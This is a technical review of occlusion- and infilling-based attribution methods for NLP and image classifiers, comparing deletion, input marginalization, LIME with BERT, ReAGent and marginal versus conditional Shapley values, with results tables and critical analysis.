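Harbecke's 2021 master's thesis, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, lists the replacements for another fragment, "good film, but very glum", which the classifier gives a 0.98 probability of being positive. The averages below cover only the replacements that BERT drew at least twice, so the attributions are approximate.

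| Word | Most frequent replacements (draws out of 100) | Average output | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good (34), nice (10) | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| film | looking (11), news (5) | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| glum | bad (26), short (11) | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Deletion gives nearly all the importance to "good", because the classifier rates the fragment without it as negative. OLM gives "good" less importance than "film" or "glum", since many of BERT's alternatives to it are also words of praise. "Film" gets the most because its replacements produce phrases like "good morning" and "good idea", which the classifier usually rates as negative. "Glum" seems to support the positive prediction because BERT often proposes "bad" instead. Each of these numbers correctly measures how the classifier responds to the replacements, but a reader who took "film" for a word of praise would misunderstand the explanation.

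Harbecke and Alt measured how much OLM's attributions differ from those of other methods. They explained the predictions of RoBERTa models trained on three tasks, computed the correlation between OLM's attributions and each other method's over the words of each input, and averaged the results across inputs. The tasks included MNLI, a sentence-pair task like SNLI, and CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

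| Correlation with OLM | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Unknown token | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Infilling changes the rationales, but the two constant fills also produce rationales that differ from each other, with a correlation of 0.73 on MNLI. Random sampling probably lowers OLM's correlations a little. The correlations don't show which method is more faithful, and Harbecke and Alt say that no general way to evaluate explanations exists.

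CoLA is an unusual case because the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Deleting "They" from "They can sing" makes the sentence ungrammatical, while BERT's likely replacements, such as "We", keep it grammatical. Deletion will therefore assign relevance to the words that the grammar requires, while OLM may assign almost none. Harbecke writes that OLM's approximation is valid only if all the data is supposed to be grammatical. He also points out that replacing one word at a time is restrictive. A preposition that belongs to a particular verb limits which other verbs can replace that verb, and a replacement can't be longer or shorter than the original.

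### Neutral words and sentiment words

Kim and colleagues tested whether infilling improves rationales by comparing input marginalization with *zero erasure*, which inserts the padding token. SST-2 has human sentiment tags for individual words, and neutral words should get little attribution. Over 500 explanations, the average attribution of neutral words was 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with zero erasure. In 100 sentences, the ten highest-ranked tokens included 72% of the positive words with input marginalization and 64% with zero erasure.

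Both results favor infilling, but neither is strong evidence. SST sentences average about 20 tokens, so ten tokens chosen at random would include roughly half of the positive words. The lower average for neutral words would mean more if Kim and colleagues had also reported the average for sentiment words, since a method that shrinks all attributions would also lower the neutral average. Input marginalization tends to produce small attributions, partly because it assigns almost no attribution to words that BERT can predict. Pham and colleagues measured an average size of 0.17 on SST, compared with 0.22 for deletion. That difference is much smaller than the threefold difference for neutral words, so shrinkage probably doesn't fully explain the neutral result.

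The rationales can still help with debugging. Two classifiers wrongly labeled a review negative because it called the film *Solaris* "a glorious failure", and "failure" had a very high attribution in both cases. On SNLI, words in the second sentence of a pair received about twice the attribution of words in the first. SNLI pairs the same first sentence with several second sentences, so the classifier may have learned to rely mainly on the second. Kim and colleagues didn't check whether zero erasure would have revealed the same patterns.

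### Comparison with plain deletion

Kim and colleagues compared their method only with inserted tokens. Pham and colleagues added plain deletion and ran ROAR on SST-2, removing the highest-ranked 10%, 20% or 30% of the words and averaging the accuracy of five retrained classifiers. They also ran a version that replaces these words with BERT's predictions. The classifiers' accuracy on intact text was 92.62%, and lower accuracy after removal indicates a better ranking of the words.

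| Words removed | Deletion | Input marginalization | Random choice | p-value, first two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, deleted | 74.59% | 76.22% | 89.22% | 0.037 |
| 20%, deleted | 68.94% | 70.07% | 87.75% | 0.174 |
| 30%, deleted | 67.89% | 66.54% | 85.62% | 0.197 |
| 10%, replaced by BERT | 76.79% | 77.36% | 89.38% | 0.267 |
| 20%, replaced by BERT | 71.95% | 71.56% | 88.23% | 0.631 |
| 30%, replaced by BERT | 67.62% | 67.68% | 85.21% | 0.925 |

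Deletion and input marginalization both find far more informative words than a random choice does. Deletion is significantly better in only one of the six comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the six tests independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The results are therefore better evidence that the methods perform equally well than that deletion is better. Equal performance would count against input marginalization, because it requires a language model and many more classifier runs.

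Pham and colleagues also simplified input marginalization by averaging over only BERT's ten most likely candidates. On SST-2, these candidates account for 81% of the probability on average, and the resulting attributions have a correlation of only 0.72 with those from the original cut-off. The two versions scored almost the same on deletion tests, but Pham and colleagues didn't evaluate the original version with ROAR.

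The next evaluation compared the rationales with words that people had highlighted. Attributions were turned into highlights by setting negative values to zero and marking every word above a threshold, which was chosen separately for each method and dataset. *Precision* is the share of the method's highlighted words that people also highlighted, *recall* is the share of people's highlighted words that the method also highlighted, and F1 combines the two. For e-SNLI, the table uses words that all three annotators marked.

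| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted by people | 37% | 9% | 16% |
| Precision, deletion | 0.4760 | 0.4687 | 0.1940 |
| Precision, input marginalization | 0.5129 | 0.3814 | 0.1784 |
| Recall, deletion | 0.6077 | 0.5875 | 0.2876 |
| Recall, input marginalization | 0.5245 | 0.5699 | 0.0630 |
| F1, deletion | 0.5338 | 0.5214 | 0.2317 |
| F1, input marginalization | 0.5186 | 0.4570 | 0.0931 |

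Deletion has the higher F1 on all three datasets. The difference is small on SST, where input marginalization has better precision, and largest on MultiRC. But MultiRC is a poor test of either method. Its annotators marked whole sentences, which Pham and colleagues converted into highlights for every word, and neither method's precision is much better than the roughly 0.16 expected from choosing words at random.

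The choice of threshold probably also hurt input marginalization on MultiRC. The lowest threshold the researchers tried, 0.05, worked best for both methods. Input marginalization's attributions on this dataset average only 0.02 in magnitude, so it highlighted 6% of the words, while deletion highlighted 27%. A lower threshold might have closed part of the gap in recall.

The e-SNLI result is more convincing, since deletion is better there on both precision and recall. It still measures only plausibility, not faithfulness.

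### Replacing half the words

LIME deletes about half the words in a text, so it leaves more gaps for natural replacements to fill than single-word deletion does. Pham and colleagues therefore built a version of LIME in which BERT fills each gap with its most likely token. They used only the most likely token because averaging over many candidates would have been too slow. It made little difference whether BERT filled the gaps all at once or one at a time.

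This table gives accuracy on SST-2 after retraining, as before, and repeats the figures for single-word deletion.

| Words removed | LIME | LIME with BERT | Single-word deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, deleted | 75.51% | 73.99% | 74.59% |
| 20%, deleted | 75.30% | 72.22% | 68.94% |
| 30%, deleted | 77.45% | 70.82% | 67.89% |
| 10%, replaced by BERT | 78.14% | 74.13% | 76.79% |
| 20%, replaced by BERT | 73.44% | 70.44% | 71.95% |
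| 30%, replaced by BERT | 70.57% | 70.48% | 67.62% |

LIME with BERT beats ordinary LIME in every row, by 0.1 to 6.6 points. It also leads by about three points at each level in a third version of the test, which fills the gaps with a BERT trained further on SST-2. This consistency is more persuasive than the size of any one difference. The largest difference is suspicious because ordinary LIME's accuracy rises from 75.30% to 77.45% when the researchers delete more words, and losing information can't raise accuracy. The retrained classifiers may have learned to guess the label partly from which words were missing, the kind of leak that Jethani and colleagues warn about.

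Infilling also brings LIME only up to the level of single-word deletion, a much simpler method. LIME with BERT does better in three of the six rows and deletion does better in the other three, although LIME runs the classifier on 1,000 altered copies of the input and deletion on about 20.

BERT's replacements didn't bring LIME closer to human annotations. On SST, F1 was 0.5677 for ordinary LIME, 0.5573 with BERT, and 0.5566 with BERT trained further on SST-2. These experiments can't distinguish between two possible reasons. The rationales may have become more faithful to a classifier that uses different words than people do. It could also be that BERT, given only half a review, often produces a different review, so LIME's weights reflect both the missing words and the invented ones.

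### Phrases and whole edits

Pham and colleagues suggest that infilling may be more useful for phrases, because deleting several neighboring words disturbs the classifier more than deleting one. The two-token formula can in principle handle phrases of any length, but because it multiplies probabilities, the completion with the most probable words often gets nearly all the weight, as Chen, Jiang and Tu (2024) found in *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement*.

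Suppose BERT gives each word in one five-word completion a probability of 0.6, and each word in another a probability of 0.3. Multiplying the word probabilities gives the first completion 32 times the weight of the second. Chen, Jiang and Tu average them instead, which reduces the ratio to 2 to 1. This lets more completions influence the result, but the weights no longer measure how likely each completion is, so the result no longer estimates the conditional average.

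They use these attributions to train a classifier rather than to explain a finished one. During training, they replace all the words that people marked as important and, separately, the same number of randomly chosen other words. They penalize the classifier unless the attribution of the marked words exceeds that of the random words by a set margin. They report that this improves accuracy, especially when training data is scarce. As with the image labels of Jojic and colleagues, the fact that the attributions are useful for training doesn't show that they are faithful.

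Other researchers use language models to rewrite part of a text and present the edited version as the explanation. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes three such systems. MiCE searches for edits that change the classifier's prediction. CREST masks the important words and then has a language model fill the gaps. Polyjuice generates varied, realistic alternatives to a sentence for general use. An edit that changes the prediction shows only what *could* overturn that prediction, as with the steered image fills.

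### Explaining generated text

A generative language model writes by predicting the next token again and again, so each token it writes can have its own explanation. The question is which earlier tokens made that prediction likely. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, answer it by replacing parts of the text with predictions from RoBERTa. Their method works as follows:

1. Give each token in the text a random importance score.
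2. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
3. Run the generative model and record d, the fall in the probability of the token it originally wrote.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens if d is positive and lower the scores of the others. If d is negative, do the opposite. Then rescale all the scores so that they add up to 1.
5. Stop when replacing the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores still leaves the original token among the model's top three predictions. Otherwise, return to step 2.

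Before rescaling, step 4 multiplies each replaced token's score by (1 + d)/(1 − d) and divides every other score by the same factor. If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, d is 0.4 and the factor is 2.33. A single round doesn't show which of the replaced tokens mattered, but a token that is often replaced when the probability falls will end up with one of the highest scores. The final explanation averages three runs. The method works with online models too, as long as the service reports output probabilities.

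Zhao and Shan tested the method on six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They used soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which set random entries in each token's numerical representation to zero. Soft comprehensiveness zeroes more entries in tokens with high attributions and measures how much the model's predictions change. Each result is the logarithm of the method's score divided by a random ranking's score, so a result above zero is better than random.

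On prompts designed to elicit a particular word, such as "Tokyo" after a story about landing in Japan, ReAGent's average soft comprehensiveness was 5.402. The next best method, integrated gradients, scored 1.865. The scores were much closer when the task was to continue Wikipedia biographies, with 1.982 for ReAGent and 1.906 for LIME.

A second test used the same prompts but checked the rationales directly. A good rationale for "Tokyo" should contain "Japan" and nothing from an irrelevant sentence the researchers inserted. ReAGent's rationales contained the right word in 93.0% of cases and avoided the irrelevant sentence in 71.0%. Averaging the model's attention weights did about as well, with 93.6% and 70.7%. The test covered only one small model, but it comes closer than the soft scores to checking rationales against a known correct answer.

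An appendix gives a more basic reason to doubt the RoBERTa replacements. Zhao and Shan also tried replacing tokens with random words from the vocabulary, which usually turns the text into nonsense.

| Model | Soft comprehensiveness, RoBERTa | Soft comprehensiveness, random words | Average rounds, RoBERTa | Average rounds, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 354M | 2.269 | 5.578 | 244 | 4,041 |
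| GPT-2, 1.5B | 5.105 | 8.173 | 239 | 4,379 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 2.739 | 6.908 | 364 | 3,126 |
| OPT, 350M | 3.141 | 3.947 | 108 | 3,776 |
| OPT, 1.3B | 4.657 | 7.511 | 265 | 4,291 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 7.486 | 9.426 | 259 | 4,878 |

Random words score higher than RoBERTa's replacements for all six models. On soft sufficiency, they score higher for four of the six. RoBERTa's clear benefit is speed, since the method stops after 9 to 35 times fewer rounds.

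The scores don't support the idea that natural replacements make these explanations more faithful, but they don't prove that unnatural replacements give better explanations either. The runs with random words had many more rounds to average out noise, and a fair comparison would use the same number for both. The test also damages the text by setting numbers to zero, which may favor explanations that come from damaged text.

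### Recent methods for language models

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies ReAGent to longer passages, as one of several methods for tracing how a model's written reasoning depends on earlier text. For larger replacements, it uses Longformer, a model built for long documents, instead of RoBERTa. Another method in the comparison replaces whole sentences with a constant fill, the end-of-text token.

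*Noiser* (2025) objects that replacing a token can itself push a text out of distribution. The language model that generates the replacement may choose a word that fits the grammar but makes the whole passage very unlikely. Noiser instead adds random noise to a token's numerical representation, small enough to leave the prediction unchanged, and measures how robust the model being explained is to it. This avoids inventing new content, but it tests how sensitive the model is to small changes in a word's representation rather than what the model would do without that word.

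Researchers still use constant fills. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) masks a token by replacing its numerical representation with zeros, an average or a special marker. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, tests its attributions by blurring image regions and replacing words in the question with padding. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids fills in its tests by blocking the model's attention to the selected tokens, as researchers have also done with vision transformers. Unlike deletion, blocking attention leaves every other token in its original position.

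A language model can also serve as its own generator. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the attribution of a token in a prompt as

log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with the token unknown) ]

The second probability is an average over every token that could stand in that position, as in input marginalization. The difficulty is that a generative model predicts each token only from the text before it, while the average needs the probability of a candidate given the text on both sides. Bayes' rule provides this:

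p(candidate | before, after) ∝ p(candidate | before) · p(after | before, candidate)

Later words can reverse which of two candidates for a masked token is more likely, as in this example with invented numbers for the phrase "prepare hot air balloons". After "prepare", the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.01 and "large" a probability of 0.05. It gives "air balloons" a probability of 0.2 after "hot" but only 0.0001 after "large". The products are 0.002 and 0.000005, so if these were the only two candidates, "hot" would have a probability of 99.75%.

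When the model being explained also generates the replacements, they are likely according to that model, so a mismatch between two models can't distort the result. But this also removes an independent check, since any error in what the model has learned about language affects both the replacements and its predictions on the altered text.

The method requires the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens, which are easy to get from a model run locally but often not from an online service. It also takes a lot of computation, since the full average for a 20-token prompt and a 50,000-token vocabulary would require a million runs of the model. Shilpika and colleagues applied it to eight models but only seven prompts, too few to establish whether its attributions are more faithful than those from simpler replacements.

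## Predictable features and the credit they lose

In a phrase like "prepare hot air balloons", the other words make "hot" easy to predict. If "hot" is masked, a generator will usually put the same word back, so the classifier receives the original sentence and its output doesn't change. Zintgraf and colleagues noticed this effect in 2016 while developing prediction difference analysis. They wrote that when the fill depends on the surroundings, a pixel gets a high attribution only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from the pixels around it.

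The rule follows from the way the average works. Suppose the generator restores the original content with probability q, and let m be the classifier's average output over all the other fills. Then

average output = q · f(x) + (1 − q) · m

f(x) − average output = (1 − q) · (f(x) − m)

The difference f(x) − m measures how much the classifier's output differs between the original content and the alternatives. The factor 1 − q measures how hard the content is to predict. The attribution is their product, so it is close to zero whenever either of them is. In the film example, "great" had a probability of 0.3, and the classifier's average output for the other three words was 0.686. The fall in probability is therefore 0.7 × 0.264, or 0.185, which matches the 0.95 − 0.765 calculated earlier.

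For images, q is the probability of drawing a fill that leaves the classifier's output about the same as with the original patch, because a generator almost never restores a patch pixel for pixel. With an inpainter that always returns the same completion, q is either 0 or 1. If that completion restores the evidence, the region gets no credit.

Zintgraf and colleagues saw the reduced credit as an improvement, because predictable pixels are in a sense redundant. Five years later, Pham and colleagues called the same property a major theoretical flaw.

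### The hot air balloons

The main example comes from e-SNLI. A classifier compares "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" with "A group of people prepare cars for racing". The correct label is "contradiction". BERT restores "hot" with probability 0.9997, "air" with 0.9877 and "balloons" with 0.9628. Input marginalization, which averages the classifier's output over BERT's candidates, gives these words almost no credit, although human annotators marked "hot" and "air" as important.

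Pham and colleagues measured how common predictable words are by replacing single words with BERT's most likely candidate and counting how often it matched the original.

| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word restored, all words | 48.94% | 59.43% | 64.78% |
| Original word restored, words people highlighted | 41.25% | 42.74% | 68.55% |
| BERT's average probability for a correctly restored word | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

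They describe the rate for highlighted words as similarly high, but on e-SNLI it is almost 17 points lower than for all words. People tend to highlight words that carry specific content, and these are harder to guess than "of" or "the". Important words therefore lose credit less often than words overall. MultiRC is the exception, probably because its annotators highlighted whole sentences.

The example also depends on removing one word at a time, because each of the three words is predictable only when the other two are still there. If all three were missing, BERT would have to complete "A group of people prepare ... for takeoff", and planes or rockets would be reasonable guesses. The phrase as a whole could then get a high attribution. Deleting "hot" on its own isn't clearly a better test, since "air balloons" still contradicts "cars".

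### Randomizing the classifier

Pham and colleagues also ran their version of the randomization test on three SST-2 and three e-SNLI classifiers. The test replaces a classifier's final layer with random weights, and a larger change in the attributions counts as better.

| | SST-2 | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions that changed sign, deletion | 71.41% | 56.07% |
| Attributions that changed sign, input marginalization | 62.27% | 49.57% |
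| Average change in attribution, deletion | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Average change in attribution, input marginalization | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Input marginalization changes less on every measure, and the attributions of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stay near zero through three randomizations. The changes are smaller because randomizing the classifier doesn't affect BERT, so q stays the same. For a word with a q of 0.9997, the formula multiplies the attribution by 0.0003 both before and after randomization.

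The formula doesn't explain the sign changes. Since 1 − q is never negative, it can shrink an attribution but not change its sign, which depends only on whether f(x) is larger than m. Unless rounding turned many tiny attributions into zeros, the gap between 62.27% and 71.41% must have another cause, such as a different response to shortened sentences.

It is also doubtful that more sign changes are always better. If the signs before and after were unrelated, and positive and negative signs were equally common, about half would change, which is almost exactly input marginalization's rate on e-SNLI (49.57%). A rate of 71.41% could mean that the random layers happened to favor the opposite class, which is quite possible with so few random layers. The size of the changes is better evidence that input marginalization is less sensitive to the classifier.

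### Low credit "by construction"

Pham and colleagues also make the stronger claim that input marginalization gives highly predictable words near-zero attributions whatever the classifier does. They add that when the original word has a probability of about 0.81, its attribution cannot exceed 0.19.

This limit is correct for a difference in probabilities. The fall is largest when every alternative lowers the output to zero, and it then equals (1 − q) · f(x), which is at most 0.19 when q is 0.81. But input marginalization measures the difference in log-odds, as Pham and colleagues' own definition states. The largest possible attribution is then

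log2[ (1 − q · f(x)) / (q · (1 − f(x))) ]

This grows without limit as f(x) approaches 1. The table applies the formula to three values of q. The resulting limits were calculated for this report and are not results from the paper.

| Probability of restoring the word | Largest log-odds attribution if f(x) = 0.90 | Largest log-odds attribution if f(x) = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 1.74 | 7.88 |
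| 0.9793 ("stepping") | 0.28 | 4.47 |
| 0.9997 ("hot") | 0.004 | 0.38 |

The claim holds for "hot", whose attribution of 0.38 would look like zero on a heatmap where another word has a value of 6. It doesn't hold for "stepping", the paper's other main example, if the classifier is confident enough. At a confidence of 0.999, "stepping" could have an attribution of 4.5, and it would still have about 3.5 if the alternatives lowered the output only to 0.5 on average.

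Such confidence is not unusual. For five SST-2 texts that Pham and colleagues print in full, the classifier's confidence is 0.9996, 0.9994, 0.9950, 0.9868 and 0.7999. If "stepping" gets a near-zero attribution from a classifier this confident, the reason is partly the classifier itself, whose prediction barely changes when the text says "rolling stone" or "casting stone" instead. After randomization, the limit on the attribution is probably much tighter, because a new random layer usually gives less extreme probabilities. At a probability of 0.5, no alternative could give "stepping" an attribution above 0.06.

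Log-odds thus partly undo the effect of predictability, but only for confident predictions. This makes attributions hard to compare between texts, since the same word's attribution can reach 4.5 in one text and only 0.28 in another, even with the same q.

One possible remedy is to exclude the original word from the average, which removes the factor 1 − q and leaves f(x) − m. Pham and colleagues reject this because the remaining candidates together have almost no probability, and inserting them would produce the unnatural text that infilling is meant to avoid. The objection is convincing for "hot", whose best alternative, "compressed", has a probability of 0.0001. It is weaker for a typical restored word, where the alternatives together have almost a fifth of the probability.

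### Two copies of one feature

Whether low credit is an error depends on what the attribution is supposed to measure. An example from Janzing and colleagues distinguishes the possibilities. A model receives two identical inputs, A and B, which are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. It returns A and ignores B, so when both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average.

When a feature with value 1 is removed, infilling restores the 1 from the other copy, so leave-one-out gives both features zero credit. Shapley values, which average over every order of adding the features, split the credit equally between them when the fills are conditional. With marginal fills, both methods credit only A.

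| Fill | Leave-one-out, A | Leave-one-out, B | Shapley value, A | Shapley value, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional (infilling) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The zeros from infilling correctly measure what each feature adds once we know the rest, but they are wrong as a measure of which feature the model uses. They could mislead a developer who suspects that a classifier recognizes freight cars by the rails. If the inpainter rebuilds every covered piece of rail from the rails on either side, no piece will get much credit, even if the rails alone determine the prediction.

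A zero also doesn't by itself justify dropping a feature, because either A or B could be dropped, but not both. *MinShap* (2026) points out, in discussing feature selection, that Shapley values have the opposite weakness. A feature that adds no information once all the others are present can still get a positive value, because it adds information when some of them are missing. *MinShap* therefore replaces the average over orders with a measure aimed directly at redundancy.

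Perfect copies are an extreme case. If B matches A only 90% of the time, infilling A gives an average output of 0.9, so A gets 0.1 and B still gets zero. This ranks the features correctly but greatly understates how much the model relies on A. Conditional Shapley values account for the full difference of 0.5, but they give 0.3 to A and 0.2 to B, which the model ignores.

### Intervention or the data manifold

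Janzing and colleagues consider any credit for B a mistake. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number a program receives. A patient's blood pressure is related to age and weight, but someone can enter any blood pressure into the program without changing the other inputs. They argue that to explain the program, we only need to know that its inputs cause its output, so they prefer the marginal average.

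This argument was also a criticism of SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values. SHAP was defined in theory with the conditional average, but its code used the marginal average as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average was the right quantity, and they wanted to stop other researchers from trying to bring it closer to the conditional one.

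Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this than conditional ones, on simulated data and on measurements from smartphones. But for a linear model that product is the marginal Shapley value, as Chen and colleagues also note, so the conditional values could not have come closer.

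Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional Shapley values in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The *data manifold* is the part of the input space where real data lie. In the example with two copies, it consists of two points, with A and B both 0 or both 1. A model that outputs A, a model that outputs B and a model that outputs their average behave identically on both points, and differ only on inputs that never occur. Marginal Shapley values give these models three different explanations, while conditional ones give 0.25 to each feature for all three.

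Frye and colleagues argue that someone can use this in practice to hide a bias. They trained a network on 1994 US census data to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in output when the recorded sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. With marginal fills, the importance of sex fell to zero, but with conditional fills, the explanations of the two networks remained similar.

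Both results are correct, but they apply to different questions. Zero is the right attribution for a woman who asks whether the new network would have given her a different prediction had the form said "male", because it would not have. But zero would mislead a regulator who asks whether the network still treats men and women as differently as before, because the network can infer sex from the other 12 features.

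Frye and colleagues also argue that a model's outputs away from the data may be meaningless. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value, which made these points outliers. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give the five highest attributions to those five features.

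Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. The marginal method combines features from different points, so it often mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1 and creates new outliers. This experiment is more persuasive than the ones with linear models because the detector responds to combinations of features, as deep networks do. It still favors conditional fills somewhat, since these points are unusual because they break a correlation, and the conditional method uses the exact correlations.

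### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues hold that neither side is right in general. They recommend marginal fills to explain a model and conditional fills to learn about the data, so a feature can deserve credit in one explanation and none in another. They illustrate this with a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years, based on a health survey of 25,535 people. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still assign importance to body mass index, because it is correlated with the features the model uses, and they reduce the importance of the other features.

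This is an error for a doctor who wants to know how the model works, but it could help an auditor check whether a model depends indirectly on an attribute that its developers left out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a simple correlation analysis would also reveal the connection.

They also found another way to spread credit over related features. In their simulated search for genes that affect a drug response, they trained a model that itself spreads weight across correlated genes and explained it with marginal fills. This worked about as well as using conditional fills. Training the model took seconds, while the calculations behind the conditional values took six hours.

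With images, marginal fills can bring back the problem of strange inputs. Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional fills on handwritten digits. The conditional maps showed the pen strokes clearly, while the marginal maps were fainter and more diffuse. With marginal fills, the network could make sensible predictions only when most of the original pixels remained.

### Attempts at a compromise

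*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports no consensus on the dispute and argues that both kinds of explanation can be manipulated. Someone who changes a model only where data are rare can alter its explanations without affecting its measured accuracy. The paper proposes multiplying the model's output for each altered input by that input's probability density, so that unlikely inputs have little influence.

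Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that this method explains the product of the model and the density instead of the model. In their example, two independent features each follow a standard normal distribution, and the model is f(x) = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model's output, so the product depends only on x₂. The method therefore gives x₁ no credit, although x₁ is the only feature the model uses.

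Their own method sets features by hand, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but discards any altered input that falls outside the data manifold. A second classifier, trained to recognize realistic inputs, is used to filter them. This keeps meaningless outputs out of the explanation and often avoids giving credit to unused features. If B matches A 90% of the time, all four combinations of A and B occur in the data, so the method discards nothing and gives A 0.5 and B zero.

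With perfect copies, though, it discards every input where A and B differ. Only the two real points remain, so each feature gets 0.25, as with conditional fills. No method that stays on the manifold can identify which of two identical features a model uses, because it excludes the only inputs that would show the difference. For images and text, showing that a very predictable word or patch matters therefore requires testing the classifier on something unusual.

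*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead uses knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world. If B causes A, then B influences the output through A and receives credit even though the model ignores B. If A causes B, changing B affects neither A nor the output, so B receives no credit. The method can also report direct and indirect effects separately. It suits a table of medical data where doctors understand the causes, but in a photograph it is difficult to say which patch causes another.

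Recent work mostly chooses between marginal and conditional fills according to the explanation's purpose, as Chen and colleagues did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says this choice is often the most consequential modeling decision in a Shapley explanation, and matches marginal fills to debugging and conditional fills to measuring predictive importance. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also prefers conditional fills for identifying which features carry information, but notes that recent versions of widely used software default to marginal ones.

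People who use explanations may also find marginal fills easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several kinds of Shapley explanation. The kind they found clearest draws each missing feature separately, ignoring even the correlations among them. It produces the most unrealistic inputs of the variants described here, so its clarity is not evidence that its attributions are correct.

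## The generator's errors and biases in the explanation

Conditional fills have to come from a generator, whose distribution p_G can differ from the true conditional distribution p. The *leak* is the part of an attribution that would change if the generator changed but the classifier stayed the same.

According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), when a generative model alters an image to explain a classifier, the result may reflect the generator's inductive biases (its built-in preferences for some outputs over others) as well as the classifier. The paper also warns that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation.

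### The size of the leak

If the classifier's output lies between 0 and 1, the error in the average output can't exceed the *total variation distance* between the two distributions:

|average under p_G − average under p| ≤ ½ · Σ |p_G(v) − p(v)|

The sum covers every possible content v of the gap. Half of it is how much probability the generator moves in total from contents it makes too unlikely to contents it makes too likely. The error reaches this limit when the classifier outputs 1 for every content the generator makes too likely and 0 for every content it makes too unlikely.

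In the film example, suppose that the four probabilities given earlier are the true ones, and that a second generator favors praise.

| Candidate | True probability | Second generator | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.93 |
| great | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| dull | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The second generator shifts 0.15 of the probability from criticism to praise, so the average can be off by at most 0.15. It rises from 0.765 to 0.894, an error of 0.129. The attribution of "great" falls by more than half, from about 2.55 to 1.17 in log-odds, although the classifier is the same.

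The limit doesn't apply to attributions measured in log-odds. If the true average is 0.99 and the generator's average is 0.999, the error in probability is only 0.009, but the attribution is off by 3.3 in base-2 log-odds. Confident predictions are therefore the most sensitive to small errors in the generator.

For images, the limit is correct but nearly useless. An inpainter that always returns the same completion puts all its probability on one image, while the true distribution covers an enormous number, so the total variation distance is close to 1. The leak depends only on how the fills affect the classifier. A photorealistic inpainter can cause a large leak by adding a small beak, while one that draws every leaf in the wrong place can cause none if the classifier responds to all foliage in the same way.

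### Putting the removed object back

Inpainters are trained to restore what the mask covered, so if it covered a bird, they learn to paint the bird back. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RORem*, blame this training for many failures of object removal, where the user wants the background instead. The inpainting version of SDXL removed objects successfully in 7.6% of cases, and in 76.2% after they trained it further on about 200,000 pairs of images with and without an object. During annotation, they also counted blurry fills and wrong new content as failures, so the low initial success rate doesn't measure how often the object itself came back.

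Restoring the masked object can be correct in an explanation. If half a bird is visible outside the mask, the hidden half was almost certainly bird as well, and the conditional average has to reflect that. Restoration causes a leak only when it happens more often than the visible part of the image justifies. Conversely, a model trained to remove objects estimates what the scene would look like without the object, as the inpainter trained on healthy mammograms does for disease, so its fills can differ from the conditional average even when each one is perfect.

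The generator can also infer what the object was from the mask's shape. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025), which proposes training a diffusion model to produce consistent fills when the mask changes slightly, reports that earlier inpainters often follow the mask's shape and generate a new object or recreate the original. A mask cut exactly around a bird has the outline of a bird, so the generator still has some of the evidence that the researchers meant to remove. A box or a widened mask hides the outline but also removes some of the background.

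Some removal systems receive the object as input. *OSOR* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives its model the whole image and uses the mask only to show where to edit. This helps the model remove shadows and reflections, but the fill can then depend on the pixels that an explanation is supposed to withhold. Such dependence violates Covert and colleagues' first requirement for a removal rule. Li and colleagues blank out the masked region before their model receives the image, because supplying the complete image can leave a transparent trace of the object.

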